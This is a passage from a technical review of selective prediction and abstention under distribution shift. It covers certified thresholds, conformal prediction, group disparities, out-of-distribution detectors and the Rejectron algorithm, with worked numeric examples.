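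Comparing a system with its ceiling also shows whether poor coverage comes from poor ranking or from a shortage of right answers. The earlier results of Zheng and colleagues include an example of each:

| Text | Sentences with no error | Ceiling at 5% risk | Result of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company filings | 65.7% | 69% | below 2% risk at 40% coverage |
| Financial news | 41.2% | 43% | 15–25% risk at low coverage |
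| General social-media posts | about 5% | about 5% | no usefully large error-free subset |

On financial news, a perfect confidence score would have let the model answer 43% of sentences at 5% risk. The actual scores allowed far fewer, so the main problem was how they ranked the answers. On the posts, the model was right only 5% of the time, and the scores barely separated those correct answers from the errors. The area under the risk-coverage curve was between 0.92 and 0.95, when a useless score would give about 0.95 and a perfect one about 0.80. A model three times as large, with 1.5 billion parameters, was wrong on 86% of the posts instead of 95%, so a perfect score would let it answer 15% of them at 5% risk.

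The ranking deteriorated faster for some scores than for others. Zheng and colleagues measured ranking quality by AUC, which here is the chance that a correctly extracted name scores higher than an incorrect one.

| Score | Filings | News | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole output | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the words in the name | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Agreement among five sampled outputs | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

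An operator who tested the three scores on filings would have picked the first, which was the worst on both kinds of unfamiliar text. Zheng and colleagues suggest that formatting explains its decline. The model writes its answers in a fixed template. Once it has learned the template, it gives the brackets and field names a probability near 1 whatever the sentence contains. These tokens outnumber the uncertain ones and keep the average high. A BERT model that was much more accurate on filings had an even steeper decline, from 0.92 to 0.63 on news and 0.62 on posts.

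Agreement between samples has a different weakness because it misses mistakes the model repeats. On the posts, the model kept mislabelling prominent capitalised words as people or organisations, and did so in all five samples. The name probability was more useful for catching invented names. The least confident third of the model's extractions from posts contained 67% of the names that did not appear in the text. Each test set has only about 300 sentences, so small differences between scores mean little, but the drop in the first row is much larger than chance would explain.

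### Thresholds with a guarantee

Choosing a threshold from a curve has a statistical problem even without any shift. A classifier that makes no errors on 20 accepted examples may still have an error rate of 10%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, called selection with guaranteed risk, allows for this kind of luck. The operator supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, a set of m labelled examples that the classifier has not trained on, a target error rate and a small permitted probability δ that the guarantee fails. The procedure then works as follows:

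1. Sort the labelled examples by confidence and start with a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the accepted examples, n, and the errors among them, e.
3. Find the error rate b at which e or fewer errors in n answers would have a probability of only δ/k, where k is the number of thresholds the search will try, about log₂ m.
4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold to gain coverage. Otherwise try a higher one.

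The rate b in step 3 solves the equation

Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k

The true selective risk is below b for every threshold tried, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the operator tests a single threshold and sees no errors, the left side is (1 − b)ⁿ. Certifying an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence therefore takes at least 59 accepted examples without a mistake, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

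On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv started with a network that was 93.5% accurate and set a target of at most 1% error, to be met with 99.9% confidence. Using about 5,000 labelled images, they certified a threshold at which the network answered 78.6% of new images, with a measured error rate of 0.92%. It could have answered at most 94.5% within the 1% limit. On ImageNet, they guaranteed that the right class would be among the network's five best guesses for 98% of the images it answered, and it answered almost 60% of them.

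The guarantee holds even with a poor score, which only makes the certified coverage small. But it requires the labelled examples and the later inputs to be independent draws from the same distribution. The equation contains only counts from the labelled examples, so it cannot account for any shift in the distribution of later inputs.

A threshold may still work after a shift. Ortiz repeated the video questions with only about a third of the frames and kept the threshold at 0.71. Coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, and selective risk stayed almost the same, at 9.3%. Ortiz regards this as a failure, because the model's median confidence remained at 0.9 after most of the evidence had been removed. But without abstention the error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so the missing frames mattered much less than one would expect from their number, and the threshold did what an operator would want.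 The result is little guide to harsher shifts, and an operator could not have known from the original test that the threshold would still work.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a related guarantee but returns a set of possible answers instead of one. The operator chooses an error level α, say 10%, and the set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. In its simplest form, the method gives each of n labelled examples a strangeness value, equal to 1 minus the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label. The cut-off q is the kth smallest of these values, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For a new input, the method returns every label whose strangeness would be at most q.

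This works because of exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the old examples and the new one is equally likely. The new example's strangeness is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values. With 99 labelled examples and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest value, and the new example's strangeness has at least a 90% chance of being at or below q. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. The assumption fails if only the new example comes from a new scanner, because the example from that scanner then always comes last.

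A system can abstain whenever the prediction set contains more than one label, but the guarantee limits the miss rate over all inputs, not over just the ones the system answers. If half the inputs receive a single label and α is 10%, all the misses could fall in that half, and the system would get 20% of its answers wrong.

Weighted conformal prediction corrects the method for a known covariate shift by giving each labelled example the weight w(x) from the previous section. The cut-off becomes the smallest q for which the examples with strangeness values at or below q hold at least 1 − α of the total weight, which includes the new input's weight. Suppose 66 of the 99 labelled images are sharp and 33 are blurred, and every blurred image has a higher strangeness value than every sharp one. The unweighted cut-off is then the 24th blurred image. If the new hospital sends two blurred images for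 every sharp one, the sets contain the right label only about 80% of the time. Weighting each sharp image by 1/2 and each blurred image by 2 moves the cut-off up to the 29th blurred image and restores the rate to about 90%.

The system also abstains when a new input is of a kind so rare in the old data that its own weight exceeds a share α of the total. No finite cut-off is then high enough, so the set contains every label. But this happens only if the operator's estimate of w(x) is right, and w(x) is hardest to estimate for exactly these inputs.

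### Certifying again with new labels

When nobody knows the shift in advance, an operator can collect labels after it happens and certify a new threshold. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SHIFT-JEV* on language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the department that should receive a customer's message. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

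They first measured how well thresholds certified beforehand hold up under an unseen shift. Their system estimates each decision's risk from signals including the top probability, its lead over the second option and the number of options. It then tests candidate thresholds from the strictest to the most permissive with the same kind of binomial bound, and stops at the first failure. Nine shifted test sets and three training runs gave 27 tests per model. The table shows how many of these tests had an error rate above the 10% target, with mean coverage in brackets.

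| Rule | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability, certified threshold | 15 (43%) | 5 (56%) |
| Conformal sets, answering only when one option remains | 14 (54%) | 9 (74%) |
| Learned risk score, certified threshold | 5 (38%) | 3 (56%) |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 4 (33%) | 6 (60%) |

On the smaller model, the learned score met the target far more often than the top probability did, perhaps because a probability of 60% means something different with 4 options than with 77. The full system, which also tries to detect unfamiliar inputs and apply a stricter threshold to them, did no better overall than the learned score alone. Saeed and colleagues offer no guarantee for any of these rules because they accept that none is possible for unseen shifts.

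With the error limit set at 5%, the system could not certify any threshold on familiar data in five of six runs, so it declined every input. Only 60 to 350 calibration examples passed the candidate thresholds. With so few, the upper bound on the error rate falls below 5% only if the observed rate is below 2% or 3%.

When a new kind of input appears, SHIFT-JEV requests a labelled batch. It trains the model on 300 of the new examples and keeps the update only if accuracy improves on held-out ones without much loss on earlier tasks. It then uses another 160 examples to certify a threshold for the new source. CLINC150 is a collection of user requests, half of which matched none of the specific options. The updated models answered none of the requests with the old thresholds. With a new threshold, the smaller model answered 44.5% at 4.5% risk and the larger one 67.0% at 3.5%.

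On banking enquiries with 77 possible topics, the updated models' top choices were correct 56% and 68% of the time, but both models still declined to answer every enquiry. On financial tweets they answered 1.2% and 7.3%, and got 40% and 27% of those wrong. These error rates are based on only about 5 and 22 answers, so they are very uncertain, but they are no evidence that the certification worked. The smaller model's risk on the original tasks was 11.6%, which was also above its target. All these results come from one training run per model. Saeed and colleagues call certification on 160 examples fragile. Larger batches would help, but people have to label them, so the system depends on people most just after a shift.

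### Groups that abstention makes worse off

A certified error rate is an average over everyone the system serves. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that abstention can improve the average while making some groups worse off. They studied five datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the right label. For example, doctors commonly treat pleural effusion, fluid around the lung, with a chest tube, so a network trained on X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, and these patients may still be undiagnosed.

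Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers answered fewer cases. The results were worse for the group with the lowest accuracy. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is correlated with gender, that group's accuracy fell steadily. In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% as the share of cases answered dropped to half, while accuracy in the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. The other three datasets gave mixed results. Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but abstained without regard to group. The real classifiers were substantially less accurate on the worst group.

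Their explanation uses the margin, which equals the confidence for a right answer and minus the confidence for a wrong one. A threshold of t removes every case with a margin between −t and t. The remaining accuracy is

P(margin ≥ t) / [P(margin ≥ t) + P(margin ≤ −t)]

They proved that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions that includes the bell curve, raising the threshold increases accuracy if accuracy was at least 50% before any abstention, and reduces it otherwise. When the classifier is usually wrong about a group, most of that group's margins are below zero, so its high-confidence predictions are mostly errors.

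Suppose the margins of a large group follow a bell curve centred on 1, and those of a small group follow one centred on −0.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1 has these effects:

| | Large group | Small group | Everyone, small group 10% | Everyone, small group 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstention | 84% | 31% | 79% | 42% |
| Accuracy with abstention | 96% | 18% | 90% | 38% |

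An operator who looked only at the average in the third column would think abstention was working well. The last column shows the same classifier after a shift in the population, such as a move to a clinic where few patients have chest tubes yet. Abstention now raises the overall error rate from 58% to 62%. The signal premise has failed completely, because the classifier's more confident answers for these patients are wrong more often than its less confident ones.

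Jones and colleagues largely prevented this by training the network to minimise its loss on whichever group had the highest loss. Accuracy without abstention became similar across groups, and abstention then improved accuracy on the worst group in every dataset, at about the same rate as for the imaginary classifier. This training requires a group label for each example, which hospitals may not have recorded. It also makes the network less dependent on the misleading cue, so in these experiments abstention worked reliably only after the researchers had made the classifier more robust.

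More recent methods set a separate error limit for each group, and Saeed and colleagues cite work from 2026 that does so for language models. With enough labelled examples from each group, these methods prevent a good average from hiding one group's failure. But in the example above, the small group's accuracy is below 31% at every threshold, so a rule with a strict error limit would decline to answer all of that group's cases. Both groups' error rates would then meet the limit, but only the large group would get answers.

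## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to catch the errors that a classifier makes with high confidence, which a confidence threshold cannot remove. The system abstains if the input seems to come from outside the training distribution, however confident the classifier is.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Suppose a classifier learned to tell cats from dogs using sharp photographs. An input can be unfamiliar without being misclassified, and the reverse, so there are four cases:

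| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | A sharp photograph of a dog, labelled "dog" | A sharp photograph of a curled-up dog, labelled "cat" |
| OOD | A blurred photograph of a dog, labelled "dog" | An aeroplane, labelled "cat" |

A system meant to avoid errors should decline the cases in the right-hand column. An ideal OOD detector declines those in the bottom row, so it discards a correct answer about the blurred dog and accepts a wrong one about the curled-up dog. Both would decline the aeroplane, for which the classifier has no right answer.

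Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured how much the two aims differ in practice. They tested 21 detectors on eight collections of OOD images, using 56 versions of the ResNet-50 network, each trained on ImageNet by a different method. They report AUROC (another name for AUC), which here measures how well a score separates two groups of images. The table compares three of the detectors. One uses the probability of the top class, and another uses the distance to the nearest training images in the network's internal representation. The third, GRAM, compares patterns of activation across the network's layers with those found in training.

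| Score | Right vs wrong answers, familiar images | OOD vs correctly classified familiar images | OOD vs misclassified familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

GRAM detects unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), images well, but it is no better than chance at detecting errors on familiar ones. The top probability is often similar for misclassified familiar images and OOD images. That is a fault in an OOD detector, but it hardly matters in a system that should decline both. An operator who replaced the top probability with GRAM because of its OOD results would lose the warning about errors on familiar images.

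### The main kinds of score

In each method below, a higher score s(x) means that the input x looks more familiar.

The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability* (MSP), the top-class probability in the table above. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016:

s(x) = maxₖ pₖ(x)

The idea is that an input belonging to none of the known classes should not match any of them strongly.

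Probabilities discard some of the information in the logits, because adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged. The *energy score* keeps it:

s(x) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

An image with logits of 4, 2 and 0 gets a top probability of 87%, and so does an image with logits of 14, 12 and 10. Their energy scores are about 4.1 and 14.1. If familiar images usually produce large logits, the first image may be unlike the training data, despite having the same top probability as the second.

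Other methods use the network's features, the numbers h(x) that it computes just before its final layer. The best known is the *Mahalanobis distance*. The developer calculates the mean feature vector μ_c for each class c and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary within classes. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean:

s(x) = −min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

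Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to the usual spread. If one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, a deviation of 5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance if it is in the first feature and 25 if it is in the second. Nearest-neighbour methods use the distance to individual training examples instead of to class means.

A third approach does without the classifier. The developer trains a generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs themselves, and uses the likelihood it assigns to a new input:

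s(x) = log p(x)

This seems the most direct method, since an OOD input ought to be improbable under a model of the training data.

Finally, *outlier exposure* gives the classifier examples of unfamiliar inputs during training. It adds a second term to the usual loss:

loss = mean over training data of −log p_y(x) + α × mean over outliers of −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)

Here p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class, K is the number of classes and α sets the weight of the outliers x′. The second term is smallest when the network assigns an outlier the same probability, 1/K, for every class, so the network learns to be unsure about outliers. For text, the outliers can be a large sample of web pages. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes such a sample as a stand-in, because developers can rarely find examples fully representative of the inputs the system will receive in use.

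### Benchmark results

AUROC summarises a detector over all thresholds, while another common measure, the *false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate* (FPR95), describes it at one threshold. A detector can make two kinds of mistake, accepting an OOD input or rejecting a familiar one. FPR95 fixes the rate of one at 5% and reports the rate of the other, but researchers disagree about which to fix. Li and colleagues accept 95% of familiar inputs and report the share of OOD inputs that are also accepted. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats OOD inputs as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs rejected when 95% of OOD inputs are rejected.

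OpenOOD, the standard set of benchmarks, counts an image as out-of-distribution (OOD) only if its class is new, so a blurred photo of a dog remains in-distribution if dogs are a training class. It also divides OOD datasets into near and far. In the original version, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD images differ from the training images only in class, while far-OOD images also have an obviously different style. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100's photographs of other classes are near-OOD, while handwritten digits and textures are far-OOD.

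The table gives AUROC for ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The energy figures come from Zhang and colleagues, and the rest appear in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026). SCALE, from *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023), rescales the network's internal activations before computing an energy score.

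| Score | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| SCALE | 0.81 | 0.97 |

With its false negative rate held to 5%, SCALE had a false positive rate (FPR95) of 16.5% on far OOD inputs and 59.8% on near OOD inputs. Detectors built on vision-language models show a similar pattern. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an FPR95 for its method of 18.2% on a far collection of textures and 60.9% on NINCO, a near collection.

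Part of this gap results from how the near and far groups were defined. ImageNet's classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not easily separate near from far by meaning, so they grouped the collections by how difficult each was to detect. The gap can disappear on CIFAR-100, where they grouped by content. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-100 with the standard loss and measured 0.81 on near OOD and 0.80 on far OOD.

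Holding the style fixed gives a clearer test. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) covers eight single-domain collections. One distance-based detector had an FPR95 of 1.1% on images from other domains and 81.2% on new classes from the same domain. Hospitals often face new classes from the same domain. For example, a mammogram showing one of the margin types that IAIA-BL was not trained on looks like any other mammogram.

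The ranking of detectors also changes across settings. ASH reached an AUROC of 0.96 on ImageNet's far collections but only 0.78 on CIFAR-10's, where the plain softmax probability scored 0.91. Mahalanobis distance improved from 0.74 to 0.93 on ImageNet's far collections when a vision transformer replaced ResNet-50. Krumpl and colleagues found that the pairing of detector and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to the 76% of the original ResNet-50, then declined slightly among versions that newer training methods had made more accurate.

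Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a detector that scored 0.33 on scanned documents, well below chance. The benchmark labeled memos as a new class, but the training data already included memos, so the detector's low novelty scores for them were correct. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the score rose to 0.91.

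### When unfamiliar images are more likely

Generative models can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar inputs than to the kind they were trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues trained several kinds of generative model on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on SVHN's photographs of house numbers. The models gave the house numbers higher likelihoods, so a detector that rejects unlikely inputs would have discarded more of the animals and vehicles than of the house numbers.

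Likelihood depends on where images lie in the space of pixel values as well as on what they show. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10's photographs but vary less around them, so they lie closer to the centre of the distribution, where the density is highest. Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximation for the resulting difference in average log-likelihood. If the two collections have the same mean, and correlations between pixels are ignored, it becomes

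mean log p(foreign) − mean log p(familiar) ≈ ½ Σᵢ cᵢ (v′ᵢ − vᵢ)

For pixel value i, vᵢ is the variance in the familiar images, v′ᵢ is the variance in the foreign ones, and cᵢ is the curvature of log p, which is negative around a peak. If the foreign images vary less, cᵢ and v′ᵢ − vᵢ are both negative, so the difference in log p is positive.

Suppose a model treats every pixel value as normally distributed with variance 1, which matches the training images exactly, and images from another dataset have the same mean but variance 0.25. The log-density has curvature −1, so each pixel value adds ½ × (−1) × (0.25 − 1) = 0.375 to the expected log-density of the other images relative to the training images. A small colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, which brings the total difference to 1,152. The model therefore gives a typical image from the other dataset about e¹¹⁵² times the density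 of a typical training image, even though it fits the training distribution perfectly. Nalisnick and colleagues showed that one class of generative model would give SVHN images higher density than CIFAR-10 images, on average, whatever its parameter values.

Detection also depends on what a model learns. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, studied flows, which are generative models that transform images into simple random noise by reversible steps. A flow trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. They found that flows mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is much the same in many kinds of image. Detection improved when they changed the architecture to favour the content of the images.

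Li and colleagues argue that better models cannot fully solve the problem. The probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x | in-distribution), and the generative model estimates only the denominator. In their example, familiar data come from a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD data from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. The correct model of the familiar data gives −2 and +2 the same density, so they look equally suspicious, although −2 is much more likely to be familiar. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far below zero would rank larger numbers as more suspicious, which is the right order here, and its AUROC would be about 0.92.

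They found the same conflict in practice. The Mahalanobis method is itself a generative model of a network's features, and it became steadily better at detecting new classes as they made it fit ImageNet worse. A modern image generator trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at detecting unfamiliar photographs of plants and animals but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately, although it had never trained on the texture collection.

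One remedy is to reject inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as those with low likelihood. That would work in the bell-curve example, where the foreign images lie about half as far from the centre as the familiar ones. But the test depends on choosing the right quantity to measure; the average pixel value, for instance, would barely distinguish the two groups.

### The argument of Li and colleagues

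The objection to detectors built on classifiers has a similar form. It can be set out in five steps:

1. An OOD detector should estimate whether an input comes from a different distribution.
2. Uncertainty-based scores, such as MSP and energy, reflect doubt about which known class is right.
3. Feature-based scores, such as Mahalanobis distance, reflect how unusual an input looks in features learned for telling the known classes apart.
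4. These quantities often disagree with the one in step 1.
5. Scale, ensembles and outlier exposure improve some results without removing the mismatch.

Li and colleagues conclude that no new scoring formula will repair the mismatch.

Uncertainty-based scores can fail because networks are sometimes uncertain about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network may reasonably be unsure which one the label names. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with images of new classes, AUROC was only about 0.6. Networks were also confident about striped textures, which match no ImageNet class, and every score Li and colleagues tried performed close to chance on them. Across 14 networks and three OOD collections, a threshold on MSP that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images. The other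 uncertainty scores accepted more than 60%.

Feature-based scores can fail because the network may not have learned the features that would reveal a new class. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they gave it images of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

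Sometimes the useful features exist but irrelevant ones obscure them. To show this, the researchers used images from ImageNet and a particular OOD collection to select the combinations of features that best separated the two. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. But the selection that helped with one collection made detection worse on others, so a developer who does not know what kind of OOD inputs to expect cannot choose it in advance.

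They also trained a linear classifier on labelled features from both sources, and they call its remaining error irreducible for feature-based methods. That is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might have found further differences. Still, the linear classifier did better than ordinary detectors, and Balachandran found a similar gap in 19 settings across seven datasets. There, a linear classifier given OOD examples had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted only to familiar data matched it.

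The fifth step is the least secure, although scale helps. For ResNet-50, 77% of images from one near-OOD collection passed the MSP threshold, compared with 56% for the largest network, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. With the largest logit as the score, the shares were 80% and 45%. These improvements are large, but the remaining error is too high for a safeguard. Some of the gains from pretraining may also arise because the pretraining data included the supposedly new classes. Li and colleagues found that AUROC jumped for networks whose pretraining data included the larger collection that the OOD images came from.

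They argue that ensembles and other methods that rely on disagreement between models would not work with unlimited data. With enough familiar data, the models converge and the disagreement disappears, but OOD inputs still exist. In their experiment, a method that represents uncertainty about the weights became worse at detecting OOD inputs as training data increased, until it was little better than a single model. However, they applied the method only to a final linear layer, where the data soon determine the weights. Large networks can agree on every familiar input and still differ on unfamiliar ones, so the argument applies less clearly to a full ensemble.

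The case against outlier exposure is stronger. Zhang and colleagues found that it helped mainly when the test outliers resembled those used in training. On CIFAR-100 it raised near-OOD AUROC from 0.80 to 0.88, but one of the near-OOD datasets was similar to the training outliers. Its far-OOD AUROC was 0.81, lower than that of several methods trained without outliers. Li and colleagues found the same when they added an "other" class to a classifier of keyboards and porcupines. Trained with cups and skyscrapers as "other" examples, the network rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

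Outlier exposure can also damage robustness. Li and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without it, then tested them on familiar classes under covariate shift, including new photographs and artificial corruptions. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10%. It had trained the network to make low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images, and this also lowered its confidence on some images it could otherwise have classified.

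### Judging detectors by the errors they prevent

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that abstention does not require an answer to their question. A detector only needs to flag shifts that cause errors, so it can be useful even if it measures what is in principle the wrong quantity.

This reply answers some of their examples. Doubt about a photograph with several objects is reasonable, because the classifier may well name the wrong one. In a language test, they used a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. About 95% of sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions passed as familiar, but that collection uses the same three labels as the training data. The model could therefore have answered many of these pairs correctly, and accepting those would not be a failure.

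The same standard changes how to interpret Zhang and colleagues' benchmark for "full-spectrum detection", which adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to ImageNet's in-distribution test set. Detectors are supposed to accept all of these images because, Zhang and colleagues argue, a person would not call a blurry dog unknown. With the added images, MSP's near-OOD AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.61, and most detectors lost more than 0.10. But the classifier's accuracy was only 54% on the enlarged set, compared with 76% on the ordinary images, so some of the rejections that the benchmark counts as errors would have prevented mistakes.

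The reply fails for new classes, because every accepted input from a new class is an error. If a system receives 900 familiar images, of which the classifier would get 90 wrong, and 100 images of new classes, then 190 of the 1,000 answers are wrong without a detector. A detector with a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar images would also accept 66.5% of the new-class images, at the average rate for MSP. We can generously assume that the classifier would have got all 45 rejected familiar images wrong.

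| | Answered | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 855 | 45 | 5% |
| New classes | about 67 | about 67 | 100% |
| All images | about 922 | about 112 | 12% |

The detector is useful because it cuts the error rate from 19% to 12%, but an operator who set the threshold on familiar data would have expected an error rate of 5%. A stricter threshold would reject more images from the new classes but also more familiar images, and the operator could not tell how strict to make it without examples of the new classes.

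Ulmer and colleagues trained models to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using medical records from their first 48 hours. They left selected groups out of training, such as patients with epilepsy or those admitted for planned treatment, and checked whether the models' uncertainty distinguished these groups from other patients. It distinguished only newborns, who differed from the training patients in more respects than any other group. The test measures whether uncertainty identifies unfamiliar patients, so missing a group matters only if the predictions for that group were also worse.

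Failing to detect corrupted data is harder to excuse. The researchers multiplied one measurement at a time by between 10 and 10,000, as a faulty device or a typing error might. Most of the models grew more confident as the values became more extreme, and AUROC dropped well below 0.5. Many neural networks behave like linear functions far from their training data, so an enormous input produces enormous logits and a confidence close to 100%. Two simple models of the data itself detected the corruption, despite the poor record of likelihood on images. Checking that each value was physically possible would also have caught the most extreme cases.

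Detectors are therefore most useful against gross changes, such as a corrupted file or a photograph of the wrong body part, and least useful against a new disease in an otherwise ordinary scan. Tests for harmful shift look more directly for signs of extra errors in a batch of inputs, but no detector can be reliable against every possible OOD distribution. Developers also design image classifiers to give the same output after harmless changes, such as shifting or slightly blurring a picture. Li and colleagues point out that using those outputs to detect such changes conflicts with this design.

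They consider an explicit "anything else" class the most natural fix for the mismatch, provided developers can collect examples representative of what will arrive. A hospital can easily do this for hand X-rays sent to a mammogram reader by mistake. To cover the missing margin types, it would need labelled mammograms that show them. With enough of those, it could train the classifier to recognise the margins instead of declining to classify them.

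## What can be proved about abstaining under unknown shift

The certified thresholds and prediction sets described earlier have guarantees only if new inputs follow the old distribution or the operator knows how they differ. Detectors fitted to familiar data are meant to handle unknown shifts, but they usually have no guarantee. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved that under certain conditions a classifier can keep its error rate low on inputs from any source, even an adversary. The classifier must be allowed to abstain and must see a batch of the new inputs before choosing which to answer.

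### PQ learning

Call the training distribution P and the new one Q. A true rule f labels the inputs from both, and the learner knows that f belongs to some class of rules. It receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it is willing to answer. Two rates matter:

error on Q = Pr(x is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x)), for x drawn from Q

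rejection on P = Pr(x is not in S), for x drawn from P

An algorithm *PQ-learns* the class if, given enough examples, these two rates add up to at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This must hold for every P, every Q and every true rule in the class.

The definition limits rejections on P because no learner can guarantee a limit on Q. If the training data don't determine the answer to any of the new inputs, the only safe choice is to reject them all. Without a limit on P, a learner could succeed by rejecting everything. The error on Q is a share of all new inputs, including rejected ones, so it can be lower than the selective risk, which is the error rate among answered inputs. A system that answers 10% of inputs and gets 2% of all inputs wrong has a selective risk of 20%.

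The unlabelled batch is essential because any classifier trained on finite data is likely to misclassify some inputs, and Q might consist of one of those inputs repeated thousands of times. That input may look ordinary by itself, and only the batch shows that it has become suspiciously common. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans from patients with a new disease, which might look normal one at a time but suspicious as a group.

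### The Rejectron algorithm

Their algorithm, Rejectron, looks for new inputs on which the training data do not settle the answer:

1. Train h on the labelled examples. If the true rule is in the class, h can fit them all.
2. Among the rules in the class that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most new inputs still accepted.
3. If the two rules disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2.
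4. Otherwise stop, and use h to answer the inputs that remain.

Step 2 needs only an ordinary training procedure. The developer builds an artificial training set with n + 1 copies of each old example and one copy of each accepted new input, labelled with the opposite of h's answer. A mistake on one old example then adds more to the training error than mistakes on all the new inputs together. The best-fitting rule therefore agrees with h on the old data and disagrees with it on as many of the new inputs as possible.

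The proof assumes nothing about how Q relates to P. The true rule fits all the training examples, so it is always a candidate in step 2. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, the true rule would disagree with it on those inputs and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, because all the candidates agree on those examples. A rejected region that contains none of n random examples from P is unlikely to contain many later examples from P.

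The size of the guarantee depends on the class's VC dimension, v, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for rules with a single cut-off ("positive from t upwards") and 2 for intervals ("positive between a and b"). Goldwasser and colleagues set ε to

ε* = √(8v ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

With probability at least 1 − δ, rejection on P is then at most ε* and error on Q at most 2ε*. For a single cut-off and δ = 5%, this gives:

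| Examples of each kind | Rejection on P, at most | Error on Q, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.4% | 18.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1% | 2.2% |

A hundred times as much data improves the bounds only about ninefold. Without a shift, the usual bound on the error shrinks roughly in proportion to v/n, where v is the VC dimension and n is the number of training examples, so the same increase improves it nearly a hundredfold. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the slower rate under shift is unavoidable for some classes. Large neural networks typically have a VC dimension far above their number of training examples, so for them the bounds exceed 100% and are useless.

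### What the assumed class decides

Suppose each input is a single number. The training examples are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those at 0.5 or above are positive. A batch of 1,000 new inputs contains 700 from the same range and 300 close to 1.5. ε is 5%.

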